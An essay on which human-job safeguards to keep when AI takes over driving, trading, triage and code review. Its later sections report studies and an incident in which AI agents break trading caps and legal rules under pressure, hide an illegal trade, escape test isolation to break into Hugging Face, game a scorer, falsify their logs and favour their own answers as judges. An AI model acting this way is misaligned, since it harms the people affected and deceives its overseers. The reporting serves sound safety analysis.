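# Which safeguards can be dropped when AI takes over a human job, and which must stay

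## What safeguards surround a human job, and what changes when AI does it

Jobs in which a mistake can hurt other people come with safeguards, such as licences, limits workers must keep to, sign-off by a colleague, and fines for breaking the rules. Lawmakers and employers designed nearly all of these for people, because until recently only people could do the work. AI systems now do some or most of the work in driving, code review, medical triage and financial trading, so somebody has to decide which of the old safeguards still protect people.

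In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive, while keeping the distance within which those cars must stop. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, mentions windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors as other equipment that such cars may not need. The pedal is there for drivers, who brake with their feet, but the stopping distance protects people such as a child who runs into the road, and the child needs the car to stop just as soon when a computer works the brakes. In its summary of the proposal, NHTSA ties stopping distance to the "primary safety purpose" of the brake standard.

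Both requirements are in the same standard. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates that standard to 1995, when its drafters assumed every vehicle would have a human driver. They had no reason to mark which clauses served the driver and which served everyone else, so someone now has to work that out clause by clause.

A *safeguard* is any rule, device, check or penalty meant to prevent or limit harm from the way a job is done. The pedal requirement and the stopping distance are both safeguards. The *operator* is whoever or whatever does the job moment to moment. In an ordinary car that is the driver, and in a driverless taxi it is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the moment-to-moment driving. An *affected party* is someone whom the job can harm and who does not control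 it, such as a pedestrian, a patient or a customer. A *failing* is a way an operator goes wrong, such as a driver nodding off, a trader committing fraud, a nurse missing a detail or a program having a fault.

Replacing the operator can change who is affected. With no driver, everyone in the car is a passenger. The brake warning light, for example, currently has to be visible only to the driver. As Sidley explains, NHTSA would require it to be visible from every seat in a car without manual controls, since passengers may need the warning to decide whether to use the car. The light also comes on when the parking brake is engaged, but NHTSA would not require this in driverless cars because the automated driving system keeps track of the parking brake itself.

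### Four kinds of safeguard

A driving licence is a safeguard on the person. An examiner watches someone drive for a short while, and the state then trusts that person on the road for years, on the reasonable assumption that their ability to drive will last. Other safeguards on the person include limits on working hours, which work because people get tired, and penalties such as fines, which work because people don't want to pay them. None of these safeguards transfers directly to software, which doesn't get tired or fear a fine.

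A driving licence is meant to establish that the operator can drive. Automated cars still need an equivalent check, and no US federal standard provides one yet. In a passage that Sidley quotes, NHTSA acknowledges that the brake proposal does not address whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario". A car could pass every test in the brake standard and still brake too late to avoid hitting a child. The agency is working on a separate test of driving ability, which would put automated cars through staged traffic with movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), the agency has already run pilot tests of junctions with several companies it has not named.

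Speed limits belong to another group, safeguards on the act, which apply to what the operator does, whoever the operator is. In trading, a broker's system likewise blocks any single order above a set size, whether a trader typed an extra zero or a trading program got stuck in a loop. Such rules usually carry over to a new operator unchanged, except that the number in a rule is worth reviewing, because whoever picked it may have had human reaction times in mind.

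Other safeguards, such as seat belts and halts in trading after a steep fall in share prices, limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Seat belts protect passengers whether a human or an AI is driving, so they must stay in robotaxis but can be dropped from robot delivery vans with no seats. NHTSA made a similar distinction in 2022, when it revised its crash-protection standards for automated vehicles and excluded those built to carry nobody, as NHTSA (2026) recounts in a later proposal on windscreen wipers.

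People also provide safeguards in their jobs without being asked, by using their judgement or refusing to do something. For example, a taxi driver pulls over when a passenger shouts that something is wrong. The federal brake standard doesn't cover this, and with a human driving it hardly needed to. Such safeguards are easy to lose because they disappear when the person is replaced, without the proposal and public comment period required to remove a written rule.

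### How much of each job AI does now

Driving has good public figures because California's utilities regulator collects them. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses that data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026 by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. That is about 357,000 a week. Nationally, Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February and was operating in 15 cities by October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Between those months, The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* put the figure above 500,000 paid rides a week. The company has about 4,000 vehicles and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

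Waymo's cars still do a tiny share of all driving. They covered 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, while Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. The cars also still get help from people. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped a car 161,824 times in those three months, or roughly once every 200 miles. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles, so on those miles they could hurt only people outside them.

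The split between person and machine is harder to measure in the other three jobs. AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies, and AI tools also comment on proposed changes, though many software teams still want a person to approve a change before it goes live. In triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care), software mostly advises. It may ask about symptoms or move a worrying scan up the queue, but a clinician usually makes the decision. In trading, computer programs have handled most trades in American shares for well over a decade, but many of them follow fixed instructions that people wrote, and people still choose the strategies and set the limits. "AI does the job" can therefore mean driving a car with nobody at the wheel or only making a suggestion to a nurse, and a safeguard that is no longer needed in the first case may still be needed in the second.

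### Keeping too much and dropping too much

Anyone deciding whether to keep an old safeguard can make the mistake of keeping one that no longer protects anybody or dropping one that still does.

Useless rules presumably cost money, as critics usually complain, but the evidence can be thin, as the wiper case shows. The federal standard defines the parts of the windscreen that wipers must clear by angles measured from where the driver's eyes should be, which is plainly of little use in a car with no driver. NHTSA expects exempting such cars to save on parts and labour, but it hasn't estimated how much because it cannot yet tell how many vehicles the change would affect.

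Delay is a better documented drawback. NHTSA first asked for public comment on removing such barriers in February 2018 but did not propose the wiper exemption until March 2026. In the meantime, a company that wants to leave out a required part has to apply for an individual exemption. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Amazon's Zoox had been giving free rides in its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. It got federal approval to charge for them only on 30 July 2026, and still needed state and local approval. Zoox may put no more than 2,500 of these vehicles on the road over the next two years, while Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year.

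Some of that is useful, because the cap gives Zoox time to show that its cars are safe. The old standards also mainly held back one design of car, the kind without a steering wheel and pedals, and didn't keep AI off the road. Waymo, the market leader, needs no exemption, The Next Web notes, because its modified conventional cars still have those controls.

They may also have held back a safer one. Sidley points out that a passenger could accidentally step on a brake pedal left over from human driving and override the automated driving system. Sidley describes this as a potential risk and cites no crash caused by it. Still, it shows that keeping every existing safeguard is not automatically the cautious choice.

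Delay would do the most harm if AI drives better than people do, because the public would keep sharing the road with the worse driver. Waymo's figures from California are encouraging but do not settle whether it does. The company reported 201 collisions from July to September, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The latest rate, 6.0 collisions per million miles, cannot be compared directly with the usual crash statistics, because the regulator counts any contact, however minor, and human drivers do not report every scraped bumper.

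Outdated rules are also awkward to enforce. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors. In September 2026, the week Tesla opened it to passengers in Austin, NHTSA began investigating why the company had certified the car itself without applying for an exemption. IT之家 reported on 3 December that Tesla's answer had been due on 30 October and that nothing further had emerged. Tesla had meanwhile started the service in Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that final rules for cars without manual controls would come soon, but the old standards remain in force until then.

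The opposite mistake, dropping a safeguard that is still needed, is harder to foresee because a safeguard can protect people the rule never mentions. Passengers about to open a car door want to see out in case a cyclist is coming, so they may still need wipers, even though wipers seem among the safest things to drop. NHTSA would expect manufacturers to give passengers a safe way of getting out, either through a view of the street or through sensors that warn of hazards. It adds that failing to keep an ADS's own sensors clear could count as a safety defect. No test is attached to these expectations. NHTSA would enforce them through its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which protects passengers less than a requirement the car has to meet before anyone gets in. The agency also asked the public to point out any safety effects it had missed, which seems wise, since there may be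 others like this one.

The brake proposal leaves a larger gap. Sidley points to a footnote in which NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop, or on how the car should respond. The agency plans to use its defect powers for now, and later to set performance standards for automated driving systems. Keeping the brake pedal would not fill the gap, because passengers in the back seat cannot reach it. In an ordinary taxi, they can ask the driver to stop. The brake standard does not list that protection, so a line-by-line review only for requirements that had become pointless would miss it.

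Regulators are also more likely to hear about an unnecessary safeguard that was kept than about a necessary one that was dropped. Comments on the brake proposal closed on 27 July. Carmakers know which parts they would rather not fit, and they have lawyers who can submit comments. The people who would miss a dropped protection are mostly future passengers and pedestrians, few of whom will have heard of the proposal.

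## How to sort a safeguard: what it guards against and whom it protects

Suppose a law makes lorry drivers stop for half an hour after every four hours at the wheel. (The real limits are more complicated.) The preamble mentions only tiredness, but some drivers use the stop to walk round the lorry, and now and then one of them finds a bad tyre or a loose strap. These checks mostly protect people in other vehicles. A computer doesn't get tired, but dropping the stop for that reason could also remove the checks.

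A reviewer can catch most cases like this one in four steps:

1. Find the original purpose, in the rule itself or in whatever the drafters published with it.
2. List every failing that the safeguard catches in practice, including any the drafters never mentioned, and note who gets hurt if nothing catches it.
3. Cross out the failings that the new operator cannot have, and write in any that the old operator did not have.
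4. Decide whether to drop the safeguard, keep it, rewrite it or add a new one.

A safeguard can be dropped when no failings remain on its list, or when nobody is left to protect, as with seat belts in a delivery van that has no seats. If a failing remains and the safeguard still catches it as written, it should stay. If the failing remains but the person who caught it is gone, the safeguard needs rewriting. If the new operator brings a failing that no existing safeguard catches, a new one is needed. A single safeguard may need more than one of these decisions. In the lorry example, the driver's rest can be dropped, but the inspection needs a new form.

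It is easy to confuse what a safeguard guards against with whom it protects. A rule against driving while tired guards against a failing in the driver, but it also protects people in other cars, who may die in a crash the driver causes. A reviewer who assumes that a rule exists for the driver's sake because it mentions the driver will drop too many safeguards.

### How much a safeguard prevents

The list shows what a safeguard catches but not how much that matters. For that, there is a simple formula:

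*harm prevented = the sum, over all failings, of rate × share caught × harm per case*

The rate is how often a failing would cause an accident without the safeguard. The share caught is the fraction of those accidents it prevents, and the harm per case is how bad the average prevented accident would have been.

Here is the lorry stop with invented figures. Without it, tiredness would cause 10 accidents per 100,000 trips and faulty equipment would cause 4. The stop halves both, preventing 5 + 2 = 7 accidents. When a computer takes over the driving, the accidents from tiredness disappear and the stop prevents only 2. If all accidents are equally harmful, the stop has lost most of its value, but dropping it without a replacement would still mean two more accidents per 100,000 trips.

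Some accidents do more harm than others, though. Suppose the equipment accidents do three times as much harm, perhaps because a loose wheel tends to hit somebody else's car. In that case, the stop prevented 5 + 6 = 11 units of harm with a driver and still prevents 6 without one, so it keeps more than half of its value.

The share of accidents a safeguard catches can change too. The stop prevents equipment accidents only if somebody looks at the lorry, so a driverless lorry that parks for half an hour with nobody near it obeys the law without preventing any accidents. It would make more sense to require an inspection at the depot, or sensors on the wheels. If sensors caught three of the four equipment accidents, they would do better than the stop did, and a stop with an inspection would then have only one accident left to catch. A safeguard's value therefore depends on which others are in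 place. Two officials could each drop a different safeguard because the other one covers the same failing, which would leave neither in place.

Real figures are hard to find, especially for the rate. Accident records include only what got past the safeguard, so a very effective safeguard can look unnecessary because few accidents happen. The formula is probably more useful for spotting an overlooked failing than for calculating an exact answer.

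### A whole job: the metro driver

Urban railways began replacing drivers long before the current wave of AI. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without them since 1987, although an attendant on board closes the doors. IEC 62267, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the safety of automated urban railways (IEC, 2009), first lists whom to protect: passengers, staff, emergency crews and the public. It then covers the hazards and possible safeguards. IEC 62290-1 (IEC, 2025), now in its third edition, deals with the systems that control the trains.

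Both standards use *grades of automation*. At grade 1 a driver drives, with some automatic protection. At grade 2 a computer drives between stations, but a driver in the cab still checks that the track ahead is clear, according to Rail JU, the European Union's rail research body. Grade 3 has no driver but usually has an attendant, and at grade 4 the train can run with no staff on board. The table condenses one in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator on unattended trains.

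| Task | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff, partly supervised by the system | System | System | System |
| Avoid obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control the doors and check the platform gap | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-room staff or both |

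The dead man's handle can be dropped when AI replaces a train driver, because it guards against the driver passing out. The driver has to keep holding down a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if they let go. On many German-influenced railways, the driver must also release it briefly every 30 seconds or so, which an unconscious driver would not do.

Even with human drivers, the device sometimes failed. In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall in New South Wales, and the device didn't stop the train, which derailed at high speed on a curve. Seven people died, including the driver. A system that holds every train to a safe speed should slow the train whatever has gone wrong in the cab.

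But a computer can crash, just as a driver can collapse, and either can leave a train without control. Under the British guidance, a train that has stopped between stations cannot move again until its on-board system confirms that moving is safe. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, staff treat the train as broken down and start recovering it. The handle likewise stopped the train unless it kept getting a signal that all was well. So the handle is removed, but the confirmation rule still serves part of its purpose.

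Watching the track guards against hazards the driver doesn't cause, such as a suitcase on the rails, which are just as dangerous when a computer drives. The Office of Rail and Road wants unattended trains to detect obstacles and brake by themselves, where safety requires it and as far as is reasonably practicable. The faster the train, the further ahead it should scan. After such a stop, a competent person has to record the cause and confirm that it is safe to go on, so some decisions stay with people even at grade 4.

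At platforms, the train must not leave until its systems confirm that every door has closed and locked with nothing caught in it. The railway can either fit sensors that check the gap along the whole length of the train or build barriers along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is there. Barriers replace part of the driver's job by keeping people off the track. Glasgow's Subway has installed them as part of an upgrade meant to let trains run unattended.

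Some of the safeguards are new. A driver would probably feel a derailment, so an unattended train needs equipment that detects one and applies the brakes. Passengers in every carriage must be able to talk to the control room. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the railway must send some other train, or one without passengers, along the whole line to check that it is clear. The control system also needs protection from hackers.

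The guidance also specifies what should happen when a passenger raises the alarm, which NHTSA has not yet done for driverless cars. A train at a platform stays there, and one pulling out stops. Between stations, the train keeps going while controllers direct it to the next suitable place where help can reach it. The guidance is 28 pages long, which gives some idea of how much work the driver did.

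The regulator expects the result to be at least as safe as a railway run by people, a test similar to the "equivalent safety" that US law requires of exemptions. A metro that meets this test can still keep staff on its trains. The grades describe who operates a train, but staff may be useful for other reasons. Community of Metros, a group of urban railways that compare their performance, reports that some lines able to run unattended keep an attendant on every train for such reasons.

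### When a rule no longer fits its purpose

The British regulator could write new guidance for a new kind of train, but someone sorting an existing rule usually has to work with wording that suited the old technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) distinguishes four problems: a new technology may need rules of its own, it may be unclear whether the old rules apply, the old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may be obsolete.

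Her example of bad targeting is a ban on vehicles in a park. If the aim is peace and quiet, the ban wrongly keeps out an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise and bounces harmlessly off people. It may also allow a noisy "hover car" that flies over the park instead of driving through it. Lawmakers often accept a few cases where a rule doesn't fit its aim, because a simple rule is easier to follow. But they made that choice with the vehicles of their own day in mind, and they might have chosen differently had they known about later ones.

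Bennett Moses describes three ways for a rule to become obsolete. People may stop doing what it regulates, the reason for it may fall away, or it may become too expensive to enforce. A 1992 US law was supposed to get copyright owners paid when people copied music onto digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, where the law did not cover most of it. The tape rule had lost its use, but a reviewer who merely repealed it would have missed that the owners still needed protection.

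The reason for a rule can disappear long before anyone changes the rule. From 1872, California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Courts were using blood tests as evidence of paternity by the 1930s, but legislators did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980.

In a more recent review, *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, Salvador (2026) compared 62 works and found these categories sound but overlapping. Salvador arrived at four: people stop obeying a rule, it stops achieving its aim, the aim stops mattering, or the rule begins to do harm. One example is New York's requirement that drivers keep a hand on the wheel, which makes little sense if the car can avoid collisions by itself. The last category is a useful addition because it covers cases like the leftover brake pedal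 that a passenger might step on by accident.

Salvador also points to a weakness in any method that starts from a rule's purpose, including the four steps above. Lawyers often disagree about what a rule is for, and official statements of purpose tend to be vague, so two honest reviewers can reach different decisions about the same safeguard. Listing who gets hurt helps a little, because reviewers can check the list against accident reports, but they can still disagree about how much each harm should count.

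Whoever rewrites a rule must also decide how general to make it. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires anti-lock brakes. It would exclude other brakes that stop a car as quickly, so a better law would set a stopping distance. But that would unfairly exclude a car that brakes slowly but bounces off whatever it hits. Lawmakers could keep generalizing until they reached a duty to preserve human life, which no future invention would make obsolete but which would give engineers no guidance on designing brakes. She advises aiming for the most general goal that still works in practice and leaving the details to an agency that can update them faster than a legislature can. NHTSA's brake proposal, which drops the pedal requirement and keeps the stopping distance, roughly follows this advice.

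Bennett Moses's procedure is to list everything new that a technology makes possible, then check whether each existing rule still serves its purpose. Doing this rigorously "might take a professional life-time", she writes, though experience narrows the search. Starting from a single safeguard is quicker, but a company that finds the safeguard expensive will often be the one choosing it. She notes that her procedure can also expose people who use a new technology as an excuse to get rid of a rule they never liked. If a haulage firm already resented rest stops when its drivers were human, its argument that computers don't need them deserves some suspicion.

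### The same rules for everyone, or rules by function

Some legal scholars are wary of rewriting rules for AI. Abbott (2021), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law should treat people and AI alike when they do the same task, a principle he calls "AI legal neutrality". His best argument is that unequal rules lead businesses to choose the wrong operator. A hospital that hires an eye doctor pays payroll tax on the doctor's wages, but it pays no such tax if it uses an AI system that diagnoses the same diseases. If the two otherwise cost about the same and do equally good work, the tax gives the hospital a reason to automate that has nothing to do with patients.

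The same thing can happen with safeguards. A pedestrian's broken leg is the same injury whether a person or software was driving, but if the rules for software are looser, companies will automate to escape them. If the rules are stricter, a worse human driver may stay on the road. Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot*, sees this risk in laws that prohibit driverless vehicles.

Special rules for new technology also have a poor history, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). Dickinson argues that people greet an invention with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and soon break down. He would rather rely on the general principles courts already apply. Lawfare adds that badly designed statutes tend to survive because businesses organise themselves around them.

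People who would rewrite rules by function reply that many existing rules cannot apply to AI unchanged. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that negligence is judged by what a "reasonable person" would have done, and that most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Even a rule whose wording fits AI may no longer serve its purpose. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) argues that lawmakers write a rule with a particular setting in mind, and that a change in the setting can defeat the rule's goals. The lorry with no one aboard, parked in a lay-by because the rules require it, is a small example.

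Their best argument is about scale. Kolt worries that huge numbers of AI agents making quick decisions, each harmless by itself, could together do serious damage. One driver who cuts through a quiet street to save a minute bothers nobody, but ten thousand cars running the same route software could ruin the street without breaking any traffic laws. Kolt also gives the obvious reply that the law has had to cope with the superhuman powers of companies and governments for centuries, but considers its record mixed.

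The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A rule that every car must have a brake pedal applies to everyone in the same words but still favours human drivers. Abbott proposes abolishing payroll taxes for everyone rather than charging them on software, so he too would rewrite a rule after asking what it does. This kind of neutrality concerns a rule's effects, which nobody can work out without looking at its function. So it seems reasonable to start from the same level of protection for the pedestrian or patient, and to let the means differ between operators.

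Equal treatment does not solve the problem of scale. If driverless lorries are cheap enough to make ten times as many trips, the same accident rate per trip means ten times as many accidents for the people who live beside the road. The regulator may then need to limit total traffic, which was unnecessary when drivers were scarce. The limit could apply to human drivers as well.

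## Which human failings AI lacks and which it shares

Few failings are as easy to rule out as tiredness was in the lorry example. An AI system can lack the human cause of a failing and still make the same mistakes, which hurt people whatever their cause.

Most of the evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many of the tests used them as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools. LLMs now review code and answer medical questions, but the software that drives a car works differently, so these results are weaker evidence about driving.

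### Fatigue, drink and distraction

A radiologist probably misses more in the tenth hour of a shift than in the first. An AI system that reads each scan independently does not tire, so limiting its working hours would protect nobody. The same reasoning does not apply to long tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each link to find the next. Seven of the nine always succeeded when the chain had two links. With sixteen links, the best model succeeded a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links and 13% of the time with sixteen.

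Some of this decline would happen even without fatigue, because a longer task has more steps that can fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. An operator who gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one who gets 99.9% right will complete it about 90% of the time.

Mittal also found that accuracy on individual steps in long tasks fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which looks more like fatigue. But early mistakes may explain much of this drop, since someone who copies down the wrong bank balance will get every later balance wrong, however alert they are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, estimates that between 20% and 48% of agents' failures on three standard tests followed this pattern.

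Rest helps a tired person, and the closest equivalent for a model might be clearing its memory. When Mittal shortened the models' record of earlier steps but still passed on the results so far, the models got worse faster. Mittal suggests checking the work between steps instead, which seems sensible, though the experiment did not test it.

Mittal tested mostly old or small models, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks, so the exact numbers matter less than the shape of the decline. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found a similar decline in software repair. The average score of nine models fell from 83.4% on tasks with one repair to 23.1% on tasks with eight interdependent repairs. Longer inputs did not explain the drop.

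Drunkenness is the easiest human failing to rule out, because software doesn't drink. But breath tests catch normally competent drivers who are temporarily unfit to drive, and a self-driving car with mud on its cameras is temporarily unfit too, so it still needs some check before it sets off.

Distraction has a closer counterpart in AI, because a model can overlook something in a long document. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and the two other models in the test made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input. A model could therefore miss an allergy noted halfway through a long medical record, which could endanger the patient.

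Models also differ in how well they cope with long inputs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median drop in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but one of the 26 models showed no drop. *LEAPS* (2026) found that as texts grew longer, models remained fairly good at recalling a fact but got steadily worse at tracking facts that changed. A model might find every dose in a patient's record and still be wrong about the current one. A hospital should test a system on records as long as its real ones, and give the system vital facts such as allergies separately.

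### Greed and rule-breaking under pressure

An AI trader has no salary and can't spend a bribe. But much of the harm greed causes in finance comes from people trying to hit targets that earn them bonuses, and companies give AI systems targets too.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated jobs such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. One rule capped how much of a risky asset the portfolio manager could hold. All eight models refused every time the user asked for a trade that would break the cap. But when the user only set a target for returns, two models broke the cap in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%.

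Ling and colleagues also ran the job for 30 rounds and raised the target every ten. No model broke the cap in the first ten rounds. After the first increase, no permitted trade could reach the target, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The rate stayed at zero in a comparison run where the target never changed. After the increase, GPT-5.4 broke the cap every time, though it had broken rules in only 0.3% of the one-off portfolio tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have had no warning.

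The models could have obeyed the cap and missed the target, as an honest trader would. Three of them did the equivalent when setting wages and kept paying the legal minimum after the cost target fell below it. The other five paid less than the minimum at least some of the time. When the trader is an AI, rules about bonuses can be dropped, but limits on what it may buy must stay, and somebody should check that its targets are achievable within those limits.

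Fines are a common way of making people obey rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how mentioning a fine affects chatbots that choose suppliers for a company. The chatbots' instructions were to keep costs down, but they also included a law requiring suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800.

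When the law was stated as a plain command, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that breaking it carried a $2,400 fine but the company was unlikely to get caught. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's fell from 100% to 48%. Five models still obeyed every time. The researchers compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late.

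Pressure from colleagues worked on the chatbots too. Many broke the law after a manager gave them permission or an employee cited a tight deadline. It would be safer to make the purchasing system reject uncertified suppliers, whatever the chatbot recommends. The fine is still useful, but it has to fall on the company, which can lose money.

### Fraud and staff misconduct

Unlike most people who commit fraud, Okamoto and colleagues' chatbots mostly didn't try to hide what they did. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so anyone who read the reasoning could have caught the violation.

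AI systems sometimes deceive people. In Ling and colleagues' tests of deception, which included advertising a price without its fees, models acted deceptively in 7% to 28% of decisions. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, working as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid the reason for it.

The closest AI equivalent so far to large-scale staff misconduct happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI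 models.

The agents joined in despite recognising that the break-in was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. A mistake in the test had made some tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. Like Ling and colleagues' portfolio managers, these agents had a target they could not reach honestly. METR (2025) had already found AI systems cheating on its tests while aware that users did not want this.

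Some agents also worked to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer.

One protection that employers take for granted is that a dishonest employee normally struggles to find accomplices, because most colleagues would object or worry about losing their jobs. According to Greenblatt, hundreds of AI agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face within hours. The exact figures may be off, because the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read the enormous records, but the incident still undermines that protection. Companies should keep records that the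 operator cannot edit, as well as access controls, because neither depends on anyone's fear of dismissal.

### Conflict of interest

A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may be too keen on its drugs. An AI system owns no shares, but developers often use one model to mark the answers of several, including its own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places.

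According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), earlier tests often mistook quality for favouritism, since a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. Ansari and colleagues avoid this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows which judges' rankings were most accurate.

Universities hide students' names from examiners to prevent favouritism. When AI models judged answers, hiding the names of the models that wrote them barely helped, and the favouritism was slightly weaker when the researchers revealed the names. The models may rate answers more highly when they are written in a familiar style, which is still recognisable without a name.

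Precise marking criteria don't stop models from favouring their own work either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether code would pass a set of tests, a question with a right answer. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as that of unrelated models, though it was the most accurate judge of the twelve and rarely approved unrelated models' failing code. Four models showed no clear favouritism. In another test, a majority vote among models from five developers reduced the favouritism but did not remove it.

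The favouritism may extend to a model's maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and when researchers gave a model a false identity, its preference shifted to the new name. This could matter if an AI adviser recommends its maker's products. The rule against judging your own work should therefore stay, but it should require a judge from a different developer. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

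### Leaving a problem to others

People are less likely to deal with a problem when somebody else might. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can behave the same way, and that a remedy designed for people can help.

The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tried five versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

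With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real patient records, so they noticed dangerous results less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across all five models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. That is a correlation, but it fits the idea that each agent left the problem to the others.

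Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Group chats helped some teams but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for the safety of the whole program. The researchers also put one coder in charge of safety, much as companies appoint safety officers, and gave it the power to change anyone's code. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average.

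Adding a safety lead made no difference with one of the five models. On the task of building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, it raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. This combination raised the score by 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task.

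The study covered only Claude models, and Anthropic employees took part in it. It builds on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents can behave less ethically than a single agent. Gradient Institute (2025) had also warned that a team of safe agents is not necessarily safe. A company that replaces nine employees with nine agents should still put one of the agents in charge of safety.

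### Failings that are new with AI

A taxi driver with a dangerous habit at a certain kind of junction makes one taxi dangerous, but the same habit in the software of 4,000 robotaxis makes them all dangerous. In the July 2026 incident, a single OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, according to Greenblatt, although the agents were also persuading and instructing one another. Identical copies also have an advantage, because one repair fixes them all, which no training course does for people. But a new version should go to a few copies first, and the company needs a way to stop every copy quickly.

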